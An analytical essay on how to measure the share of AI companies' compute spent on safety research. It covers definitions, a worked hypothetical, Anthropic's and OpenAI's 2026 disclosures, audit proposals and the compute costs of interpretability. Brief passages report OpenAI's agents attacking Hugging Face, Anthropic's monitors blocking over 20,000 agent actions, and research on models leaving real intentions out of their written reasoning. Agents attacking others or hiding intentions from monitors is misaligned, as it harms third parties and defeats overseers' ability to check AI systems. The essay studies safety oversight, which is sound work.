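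A company also has to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or code editor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all its internal deployments that use tools, and describes this policy alongside the lessons of a July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Monitoring is meant for safety and doesn't make agents more capable, but it allows the company to trust them with more work, including work on the next model. Someone could therefore argue that compute used to monitor agents doing capabilities research should count as capabilities compute, just as a factory would probably count the guard on a saw as a cost of sawing.

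Interpretability research has the opposite problem, because it becomes less likely to count as safety under the effects rule as it succeeds. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers hope to understand how models work and to find and redesign the parts responsible for dishonesty, hallucination and bias. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer things up, but the practical gains have been modest so far. One of the field's main techniques has generally done no better than simpler methods at jobs such as lie detection. Most interpretability compute therefore passes the lenient effects rule today. If the research one day makes debugging much faster, the same experiments will count as capabilities work, which is an odd result for a measure of safety effort.

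The rules differ most in how they classify building AI systems to do alignment research, which was the Superalignment team's plan. Such a system has to write code, design experiments and interpret results, so it would be about as useful for making models more capable. Training it counts as capabilities work under the effects rule and safety work under the purpose rule, while under the team rule it depends on who trains it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that learning to make automated alignment researchers safe is especially worth serious effort, even if alignment turns out to be difficult. That claim is about making such systems safe, which is narrower than building them. A reasonable division would count training the general system as capabilities work, and count testing whether people can trust it and running it on alignment problems as safety work.

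### An invented company with 100 units of compute

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute in a year. It uses 4 for interpretability, 3 for tests for dangerous capabilities, 5 for monitoring, 6 for training from human feedback and 82 for other work. The table shows the company's safety share as an analyst adds one category at a time.

| Use of compute | Units | Safety share if this row and those above it count |
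|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 4 | 4% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 3 | 7% |
| Monitoring | 5 | 12% |
| Training from human feedback | 6 | 18% |
| Other work | 82 | – |

The figures from 4 to 18 percent all describe the same company in the same year. Under the team rule, the share is 7 percent if the safety team does both the interpretability work and the testing, and 4 percent if the testers report to the head of security. Under the purpose rule, it is 12 percent, or 18 percent if the company persuades people that the main point of human feedback is to make models behave well. The effects rule also gives about 12 percent when read leniently. When it is read literally, at most the 5 units of monitoring count, because the interpretability work helps with debugging and other people learn from the tests how to get more out of a model.

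If the company then moves 10 units from its other work to building an automated alignment researcher, its share rises from 12 to 22 percent under the purpose rule and does not change under the effects rule.

These differences could change a donor's decision. Suppose each unit costs $10 million and the rest of the field spends $100 million a year. The field's total is $140 million if 4 units count and $280 million if 18 do. Under the 1/R rule, the next dollar is worth half as much in the second case, assuming every dollar in the total is equally useful.

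The safety share also depends on the total used. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, 64 percent of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to misuse classifiers, while the rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the other research is safety research, it uses 4 percent of all compute but about 6 percent of research compute (4 divided by 68). Counting the classifiers as safety compute raises the share of all compute to 8 percent.

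### Research and running costs

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress, says safety work may need compute either ahead of time, to do the science, or at runtime, for instance to improve monitoring. OpenAI does both. Its monitors check what agents are doing now, and an hour of monitoring protects only the work the agents do in that hour. Its researchers also study monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If they find that a certain kind of training teaches models to leave their real intentions out of their written reasoning, the finding will still be useful for the next model, and for other companies if OpenAI publishes it.

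An estimate of how neglected AI safety research is should count the compute used for research but not the compute used to run safety systems such as monitors. Returns to research diminish because people solve the easy and valuable problems first. Running a monitor for a year doesn't solve any open research problems, so it doesn't lower the returns to further research.

The compute used to run safety measures also grows with the business. If the invented company doubles the number of its agents, its compute for monitoring might rise from 5 units to 10, which would raise its safety compute under the purpose rule from 12 units to 17. Anyone applying the 1/R rule to that total would conclude that safety research had become less neglected, although the company had done no more of it.

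Whether to count the running costs of monitoring depends on the comparison. Monitoring prevents harm, and 80,000 Hours counts all direct effort on a problem, which would include the work of people running monitors. Running costs therefore belong in the total when comparing AI risk as a whole with another cause, as long as the other cause gets the same treatment. A total for biosecurity would then include vaccine stockpiles as well as vaccine research. But most donors to AI safety are paying for research or policy work, and they have no practical way to pay for OpenAI's monitors. For them, the monitors matter because they lower the remaining risk. That reduction is already reflected in the scale of the problem, so counting it again under neglectedness would be a mistake.

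Monitoring AI agents can involve both routine operation and research. Soni reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its agents made, or over 20,000 actions. Screening all those decisions is routine operation, but studying the blocked actions to find out why agents misbehave is research, and probably uses far less compute. OpenAI's tests of its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, are also research.

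Tests for dangerous capabilities divide in the same way. Devising a test and finding out whether it works is research, while running it on the tenth model is closer to routine inspection. So of the invented company's 100 units, the research total should include the 4 for interpretability, somewhere between none and all of the 3 for testing, and only the part of the 6 for human feedback that was used for experiments on the method itself.

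### Whether safety and capabilities can be separated

Counting safety compute assumes that safety work and capabilities work are distinct, which some people doubt. *Defining alignment research* argues that sorting research by its effects is very difficult, because great research often connects fields in ways that nobody sees until it is under way. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that apply to every object on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that govern all life. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* claims that several past and present projects have advanced both safety and capabilities, and encourages researchers to look for more. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture, and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate the two because the company knows so much more about its own work.

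Safety work may not even be separable from capabilities work. A model that ignores its instructions is not much use, so making it follow them is part of making it capable. On this view, asking how much of a company's compute goes to safety is like asking how much of a car's engineering goes into making it steer.

This is a serious objection to any rule for slowing AI development, because a modest amount of mislabelled work could defeat the rule's purpose. AI Futures Project would prefer to avoid the distinction by requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to stop it leaking, in which case researchers would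 learn less about the most advanced models.

The objection matters much less for an estimate of neglectedness. A donor wants to know how much useful safety work other people are already doing, and a result that makes models safer is just as useful for safety if it also makes them more capable. AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that using 25 percent of compute for published safety research would help capabilities as much as using another 5 percent for capabilities directly. At that rate, 7 units of safety research would give capabilities a boost worth 1.4 units. That boost might be a reason to think that the research does less good on balance than it appears to, or that the risks are growing faster, but an estimate of how much the company puts into safety research should still count all 7 units rather than subtract the boost and count 5.6.

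The unpredictability of research does not help the sceptic much either. If alignment research sometimes turns out to improve capabilities, the reverse will also happen, and nobody can count either kind of surprise in advance. An estimate of present effort therefore has to go by what researchers are trying to find out. This favours applying the purpose rule to each project, although companies have an interest in exaggerating how much their projects are meant to improve safety.

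The objection still raises a problem of weighting. Training a commercial model on human feedback may do some good for safety, but surely less per GPU-hour than an experiment designed for that purpose. Counting all 6 units in full would therefore overstate the company's safety effort, though counting none might understate it. Nobody has measured the right weight. Still, 82 of the 100 units fall outside safety under all three rules, and 7 count as safety on an ordinary reading of the work's purpose. The disagreement is over the other 11, which are monitoring and human feedback. An analyst can list those separately so that readers who would count them can add them back.

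## What companies have disclosed and how it could be checked

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed much less than the invented company's breakdown, but in 2026 both published figures for some of their safety compute. Anthropic estimated how much of its research compute went to safety in one week. OpenAI said how much compute its new monitoring adds and how much it had moved from training to safety. All of these figures are self-reported, and each is a percentage of a different quantity.

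### Anthropic's estimate for one week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes that AI companies track how much of their research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. In it, Anthropic reports its own numbers, including an estimate that about 6 percent of its R&D compute went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July.

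Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute is smaller than its share of R&D compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. If Anthropic's split was similar, 6 percent of its R&D compute was about 3 percent of its total compute. The 3 percent figure is the one to compare with OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured.

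Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because it counts work under capabilities when the work serves safety and capabilities equally. If such work used 3 percent of R&D compute, for example, counting all of it as safety would raise the safety share from 6 to 9 percent, and counting half would raise it to 7.5 percent. But the 6 percent isn't a strict minimum, because it presumably includes all the compute from projects with both aims where Anthropic judged safety to be slightly more important.

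Anthropic also published a figure of 12 percent, and press reports disagree about what it measures. Soni reports that the safety share rose to 12 percent for research done by AI. Two reports from the following day, Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), agree that 12 percent of the compute for AI-led research went to safety. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), which appeared more than five weeks later, describes the 12 percent as the share of R&D compute that AI-driven research used, which would mean the figure does not measure safety work.

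The first reading is much more likely to be right. Three outlets writing in three languages reached it within a day of the announcement, and Bloomberg's reading is close to it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the share between 6 and 12 percent depending on the type of research, which would make no sense if the 12 percent were the size of AI-led research.

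If the first reading is right, safety took 12 percent of the compute for AI-led research and 6 percent of the total, so AI-led research can't have used more than half of the total, even if no other research was on safety. Anthropic also estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its R&D work in August. If AI-led research used the same percentage of R&D compute in July, its safety work would account for about 3.1 of the 6 percentage points. The other 2.9 points would come from the remaining 74 percent of compute, about 4 percent of which would have gone to safety. AI-led research would then have 3 times the safety share of other research. This could mean that safety researchers hand more of their work to Claude, or just that people still lead the huge training runs that dominate the rest of the compute. The inference is weak in any case, because a share of work can differ a lot from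 a share of compute.

The 6 percent is the same on either reading, so an estimate of neglectedness can use it and ignore the 12 percent. The estimate should not rely on Ghaffary's description of the figures, though. She wrote in Bloomberg that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring", but Anthropic measured a share of R&D compute and counted research as well as monitoring. Someone who took her description literally could overestimate the compute by a factor of two or more, and then leave it out of a research total because they considered monitoring an operating expense.

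One week is also a short sample, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute in a week, of which 6 go to safety and 40 to one large training run. When the run ends, the company moves those 40 units to serving customers. R&D compute falls to 60 units, and the safety share rises from 6 to 10 percent even though safety research still uses 6 units. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and an average over a year would be much more informative than any single week.

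Infobae reports another of Anthropic's caveats, that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large frontier models. Anthropic has an interest in saying this because its reported share is low, but the claim is probably true of much of the work, so 6 percent of the compute could support more than 6 percent of the research. Anthropic also writes that it expects its numbers would shift if companies coordinated to slow frontier development, so the July 2026 share may not hold in later years.

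Finally, comparing a company's safety compute with the field's other resources requires knowing its total compute as well as the share that goes to safety. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. If a company the size of OpenAI in 2025 used half its compute for R&D and 6 percent of that half for safety, safety would get about 51,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of the company's total. That is more than twice the 20 percent of compute that OpenAI pledged in 2023, which was about 21,000 H100-equivalents based on its total that year.

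### OpenAI's monitoring and its shift from training

OpenAI gave its first figure on 18 August 2026, when it announced a new system to monitor its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system increases the compute used for the work it covers by about 20 percent. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

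The 20 percent is easy to confuse with the pledge of 2023, but it is a percentage of the monitored work only. If that work is a fraction m of all compute before monitoring begins, the monitoring adds 0.2m to a total of 1, so its share of the new total is

0.2m / (1 + 0.2m).

If OpenAI monitors work that used 30 percent of its compute, the monitoring takes 0.06/1.06, or about 5.7 percent, of the new total, which includes the compute used for monitoring. At 10 percent coverage, it takes about 2 percent. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, the share would be 16.7 percent.

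The purpose is different as well, since the pledge was for research and monitoring is mostly a running cost.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the second figure when he told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10 percent of compute had moved from training new models to safety. This is an increase, so it has to be added to the share safety already had. If safety had 3 percent of all compute and gained another 5 to 10 percent of the total, its new share would be 8 to 13 percent. But Chen might have meant 5 to 10 percent of training compute. If training used 40 percent of all compute, safety's share would then rise by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

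Adding Chen's figure to the figure for monitoring could also count some compute twice, because Chen's figure may already include monitoring. At 30 percent coverage, monitoring alone would use 5.7 percent of the total, which is within Chen's range. In that case, nearly all of the shift could have gone to running monitors, with almost no increase in research.

Chen's figure can't show whether OpenAI has kept its pledge either. Measured in chips, the shift might be larger than the pledge, because 5 percent of the 2025 fleet is about 85,000 H100-equivalents, four times a fifth of the 2023 fleet. But Chen was speaking of safety in general, and a shift that lasted only a few weeks would add very little to a four-year total.

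The table converts the figures to a common base, using Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's fleet and assuming that R&D uses half of all compute.

| Figure | Share of what | Work it covers | Rough share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge: 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Research on superintelligence alignment | 1.2% of the 2025 fleet, if OpenAI owed 20% every year |
| Anthropic's estimate: 6% | R&D compute in one week of July 2026 | Work mainly for safety | 3% |
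| OpenAI's monitoring: 20% | The monitored work, before monitoring | Running a safeguard | 5.7%, if the monitored work was 30% of compute |
| OpenAI's shift: 5–10% | All compute, or a part of it | Safety in general | An extra 5–10% if the base is all compute, or 2.5–5% if it is R&D compute |

Of these, only Anthropic's figure is an estimate of how much compute safety work used. It is the best starting point for estimating the field's resources, though it covers one company in one week.

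### Other companies and the statements of November 2026

An analyst can at least estimate the total compute used by Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the organisation estimates the compute that these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI R&D and inference. It counts the compute a company uses instead of the chips it owns, because some of these companies rent most of their compute. This is the right choice for measuring a research effort. But working out a safety share also requires knowing how much of the compute went to safety, which is in the companies' internal records.

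Anthropic's 6 percent of R&D compute is probably too high an estimate for the other companies. Nearly a third of the safety staff that Glass.ai found at four companies worked at Anthropic. Compute need not follow headcount, but a company with relatively few safety researchers is unlikely to give them an unusually large share of its chips. An analyst could use 6 percent as a high guess for the other companies and 1 or 2 percent as a low one.

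Anthropic and OpenAI both made further statements about safety on 30 November 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and inference to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) differs slightly, reporting that dozens of engineers had already moved and more than 100 others were following. In their statement for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system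 could become.

Moving more than 100 people is a substantial change for a company where Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff, even if the true number was a few times higher. The effect on compute is hard to estimate, because the staff might bring the chips they had been using or might share the safety teams' existing allocation. The delay frees a lot of chips for six weeks, but UA.News notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for part of the lost time. If the company uses the free chips for capabilities experiments, the safety share of R&D compute won't rise. If it uses them to serve customers, that share will rise without any increase in safety research, as in the example of the training run that ended.

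### How an audit could work

The logs and audits that Dean and Larsen propose for verifying a slowdown in AI development would also show how much compute safety research gets.

A company would first log all the compute it uses in a database, with the GPU-hours of every job. Each entry would record the type of chip, the period and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company would keep the code and datasets, and for inference it would record which model ran and how much text it processed. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would identify that agent. Monitoring jobs would have separate entries linked to the work they monitor, so an analyst could separate the compute used to run monitoring from the compute used for research without guessing.

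The company would then convert the GPU-hours of different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, partly with AI classifiers and partly by hand. It would also estimate idle compute, which includes spare chips, chips that are down for repair and new racks that aren't yet running. Idle compute matters because safety research takes up a larger share of the chips in use than of all the chips the company has.

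Next, the company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. Besides the percentages, Dean and Larsen want it to explain its methods and conversion rates, estimate its error, and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. They also want it to describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. This sample may be the most useful part of the disclosure for a donor, because the category can include work other than safety research. If 24 of the 30 sampled projects were safety research, a reader could estimate that safety took about 80 percent of the compute in the category, give or take some 15 percentage points. Combining a few reports would narrow that margin considerably, as long as each drew a fresh sample.

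In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research, 4 percent to other research, and 2 percent to customer traffic that the company later uses to train its models. They add this traffic to capabilities, for a total of 66 percent.

They then show the same company after a slowdown, in a version that Dean and Larsen also posted on AI Futures Project's blog. Capabilities research falls to 19 percent of compute and other research rises to 11 percent, while most of the freed chips go to customers. If the other research is all for safety, the safety share of total compute rises from 4 to 11 percent, somewhat less than threefold. But the safety share of research compute rises from about 6 percent to about 37 percent (11 of 30). A company that reported only its safety share of research compute could claim a sixfold increase, mainly because it had cut capabilities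 research.

In the last step, an independent auditor checks the disclosure. Companies can misreport their compute, by mistake or on purpose, so how far outsiders can trust the numbers depends largely on this step. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's job into two parts: checking that the compute the auditor can see went where the company claims, and checking that the company has no compute the auditor can't see. The second part requires an inventory of the company's chips, including rented ones. Outside estimates such as Epoch AI's could roughly check that inventory, but they are too uncertain to reveal a small gap.

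Lifland's version has an advantage for measuring neglectedness because it makes safety R&D a separate category, whereas Dean and Larsen's main division is between capabilities and everything else. Lifland also thinks that verification is essential, while public disclosure is desirable but less necessary. Donors would need public disclosure, because an audit whose results only the company and the government could read would not improve their estimates.

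### Whether an audit could measure a small share

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on capabilities research would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even then. The figure is an estimate for a system they have only proposed, and they write that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

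An audit with a 6 percent error could confirm that a company had slowed down but fail to show a donor that it did any safety research. This depends on what the 6 percent refers to. If it means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports using 66 percent for capabilities research might really be using anything from 60 to 72 percent, which is still most of its compute. But a company that reports 4 percent for other research might really be using anything from 0 to 10 percent. If the error is instead 6 percent of each reported number, the true figure for other research would be between about 3.8 and 4.2 percent, and the error would be too small to matter to a donor.

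Part of the difficulty is that Westover and Sheffield designed their definition of capabilities work for a rule meant to slow AI progress. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible, so it hardly matters how the definition classifies them. That is sensible for such a rule, but safety research may be one of those small activities. When measuring safety research, a misclassified 2 percent of a company's compute could be half of the total being measured.

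An audit meant only to inform the public would probably be more accurate than Dean and Larsen's worst case. Without a limit on capabilities research, a company that inflated its safety share would gain some reputation but no extra freedom to train models. Donors can also tolerate larger errors than regulators. If safety compute makes up a third of the field's measured resources, a 30 percent error in it changes the total by only 10 percent, and under the 1/R rule the value of the next dollar changes by about the same percentage. An auditor could therefore provide a useful figure by examining the largest safety projects closely and estimating the rest.

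### Confidential reporting and embedded evaluators

Companies may be reluctant to publish their compute use because competitors could learn from it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), mainly from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems have automated AI research and what effects this has. Two of these are the distribution of compute and the capital share, which is the part of research spending that goes to capital such as chips instead of to people. The researchers consider both relatively straightforward for companies to track, and recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for them, potentially as totals for the whole industry.

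An industry total would work well for estimating neglectedness, because donors don't need to know which company provided the computing power the field already has. If five companies each reported their safety GPU-hours to a government office and the office published only the sum, donors would get the total and competitors would learn little about one another. But the sum wouldn't show whether OpenAI had kept a promise, and it would mean little unless all five companies defined safety the same way.

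Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is enough and that companies should use several together, which applies to compute share too. They also propose tracking the number of researchers. Comparing that with compute share would show whether safety researchers get as many chips per person as their colleagues. If a company had 10 percent of its researchers and 6 percent of its research compute in safety, each safety researcher would get, on average, a little under 60 percent as much compute as each of the other researchers. That might reflect a shortage, or safety work might just need fewer chips. Chan and colleagues also point out that AI might speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. In that case, safety could keep the same share of compute every year and still fall behind.

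A company can also have its figures checked without publishing its records by letting outsiders work inside it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the evaluation group once called ARC Evals, access to its systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. A month earlier, Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators would monitor metrics such as those in its September publication, which include how it allocates compute. METR's team is therefore better placed than almost anyone else outside the company to check the 6 percent figure.

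METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in certain narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, of which METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing a chapter of an Anthropic risk report. A compute figure confirmed by an evaluator in the lowest tier would be weaker evidence than one confirmed by METR, because readers couldn't know whether Anthropic would have approved a less flattering result.

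Even METR may not be able to publish the figure donors most need, the amount of computing power used for safety research. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. A percentage helps competitors little, and Anthropic has already published one. The total number of GPU-hours is much more sensitive, but without it nobody can convert the percentage into an amount. METR could instead publish a range, for example that safety research used the equivalent of 10,000 to 30,000 H100s, if Anthropic agreed that this revealed too little to matter.

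Another weakness, according to experts cited by NDTV, is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator some reason to stay on good terms with the company. NDTV also reports that both companies had earlier sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks. Six people studying risks, incidents and safety practices may also have little time left to check how a company classifies its computing jobs.

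In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI R&D had sped up over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the growth in R&D compute he would expect to accompany such a speedup. His argument depends on how fast that compute grew, so a published total for R&D compute would help settle the dispute. An analyst could also multiply that total by 6 percent to get the amount of safety compute.

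### Legal duties to disclose

Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose their compute use through a channel with penalties for misreporting. They suggest starting with California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company could add its compute allocation to that framework immediately. But they want the disclosure to move as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures, or to a regulation with penalties large enough to deter false reports.

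Anthropic now has such a channel. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the company had filed an S-1, the document a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors can sue a listed company over materially false statements in its filings, so a figure in an annual report for the proportion of computing power used for safety research would be more credible than the same figure in a blog post. Dean and Larsen also expect this kind of legal risk to improve the company's own checks, because its chief executive and board would want to be sure of the figures before publishing them.

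Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to giving the staff who manage severe risks appropriate resources, including compute as well as money and people. The Code sets no percentage, so a signatory could meet this commitment with 1 percent of its compute if that was enough for the risks in question. The commitment covers risk management at the company, not alignment research for the field as a whole.

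In his November essay, Amodei proposed federal rules that would go further than voluntary measures. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess risks before each new round of training and before using a model internally, submit to tests and audits by government agencies or licensed organisations, and admit embedded evaluators. The audits would focus on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. None of these rules would require a company to report its safety compute. But auditors with a legal right to enter could examine the computing logs, and lawmakers could add a reporting duty in a single clause, provided they also specified which work counts as safety and what total the share is calculated from.

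## Which safety research needs large amounts of compute

Some safety projects occupy large numbers of chips for weeks and others need only a laptop, so even an audited figure for a company's safety compute would not show how much research it makes possible. Interpretability experiments cover most of that range, from some that finish in minutes to the most ambitious, which would take more compute than training the model under study.

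### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. These numbers, called activations, hold the model's intermediate results, but people can't read them directly. Anthropic explained in May 2024 that each concept involves many of the model's artificial neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

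A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to break the activations down into concepts. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and that any one list of activations is roughly the sum of a few directions out of a very large number. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of hundreds of autoencoders at Google DeepMind on Gemma 2, a family of models that anyone can download.

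They first ran a Gemma model over billions of tokens of text and saved its activations to disk. They then fed the saved activations to an autoencoder in batches of 4,096. The encoder turns each list of activations x, which has about 3,600 numbers in the mid-sized model, into a much longer list of feature strengths f(x). This longer list has between 16,000 and a million entries, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each non-zero strength by the direction for that feature and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both halves to make the loss L as small as possible:

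L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of features in use, and λ sets how heavily training penalises that number. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations almost perfectly by using thousands of features at once, but this would not explain them.

Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and guess what it represents. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. When the researchers amplified it, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour.

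### Why the cost grows

If x has n numbers and the autoencoder has M features, its two halves contain about 2nM adjustable weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training on T tokens takes a number of operations C of roughly

C ≈ 12nMT.

Templeton and colleagues give the same relation for a fixed n, with cost proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps.

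Training a single autoencoder can take fairly little compute. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips could process a batch in 45 milliseconds for an autoencoder with 131,000 features. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. The whole project took far more compute because the team trained autoencoders on every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, at three places in each layer and at several levels of sparsity. They released more than 2,000 autoencoders and used over 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 model.

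Training sparse autoencoders on a larger model takes more compute because the model's activations are longer, it has more layers to cover, and it probably represents more concepts. Autoencoders with more features also need more training data. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that for GPT-4 the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as M^0.65, where M is the number of features. Total compute then grows as M^1.65, so ten times as many features take about 45 times as much compute. They add that this pattern must eventually break down, since each feature would end up with almost no examples to learn from. The compute needed for very large autoencoders should therefore rise even faster.

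A model with twice as many layers as another and activations twice as long has about eight times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If it also needs twice as many features, covering every layer takes about 12.5 times as much compute.

Gao and colleagues were the interpretability group of OpenAI's Superalignment team, so their work shows one use for the compute that the team was asking for. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. By the formula, this takes more than 600 times as much compute as Google DeepMind's one-day autoencoder, even before allowing for GPT-4's longer activations, although efficient code can avoid some of it. The autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations was still far from complete. When the researchers substituted it for the originals, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as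 a model trained with 10 percent of its compute.

Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, which covered only a small subset of the concepts the model had learned. Anthropic wrote that finding all of them with its methods at the time would be "cost-prohibitive" because it would take far more compute than it took to train the model. If that is still roughly true, interpretability teams could use any share of compute a company might plausibly offer, including the 20 percent OpenAI pledged.

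Sparse autoencoder research can use a lot of compute, but that is a poor reason to supply it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team that makes these tools has since given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Some other methods need less compute, such as probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to detect one concept. Templeton and colleagues argue that autoencoders have an advantage over probes because researchers train an autoencoder once and get millions of features, whereas each new probe may need its own set of labelled examples. This saves labour only for people who need many features.

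### Storage, and how fast the figures date

Interpretability also needs a lot of disk space. Storing activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of the mid-sized Gemma 2 model took about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes in total, enough to fill about 1,100 20-terabyte hard drives. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the model once to recreate them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor project for the Gemma 3 models, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much, and more than a trillion trained parameters.

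The 2024 compute figure is now less demanding than it sounds. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. A fifth of that would take one H100 between 44,000 and 90,000 hours, depending on the number format and assuming reasonably efficient use of the chip. A university group with one eight-chip server could do this in eight to fifteen months. In the earlier example of a company the size of OpenAI, the 51,000 H100-equivalents for safety could do it in one to two hours.

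*Gemma Scope*, by Lieberum and colleagues, states that the high cost of training a full set of autoencoders limited research outside industry. For a set of that size, a university may now find it harder to get the disk space and the engineering to keep the chips supplied with data than to get the chips.

### Training experiments on alignment

Alignment researchers often train models to see how a method changes their behaviour. The compute they need depends mainly on whether they can start from an existing model. Fine-tuning (further training) a model with 27 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 11 hours on a single H100, by the same rule of six operations per parameter per token. Pre-training that model on 10 trillion tokens would take 100,000 times as long, or more than a million GPU-hours. A small group can therefore repeat a fine-tuning experiment dozens of times, but hardly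 anyone outside a large company can test whether a change to pre-training would make a model safer.

The Superalignment team's best-known experiment, published in December 2023, used fine-tuning. No model existed that was much smarter than its human supervisors, so the team studied a small model supervising a large one. It trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 (2019) on the correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, many of them wrongly. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4 on the flawed labels and tested it against the correct answers. To find the best score GPT-4 could reach, the team also fine-tuned it on correct answers.

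The researchers measured success by how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (student's best score − supervisor's score)

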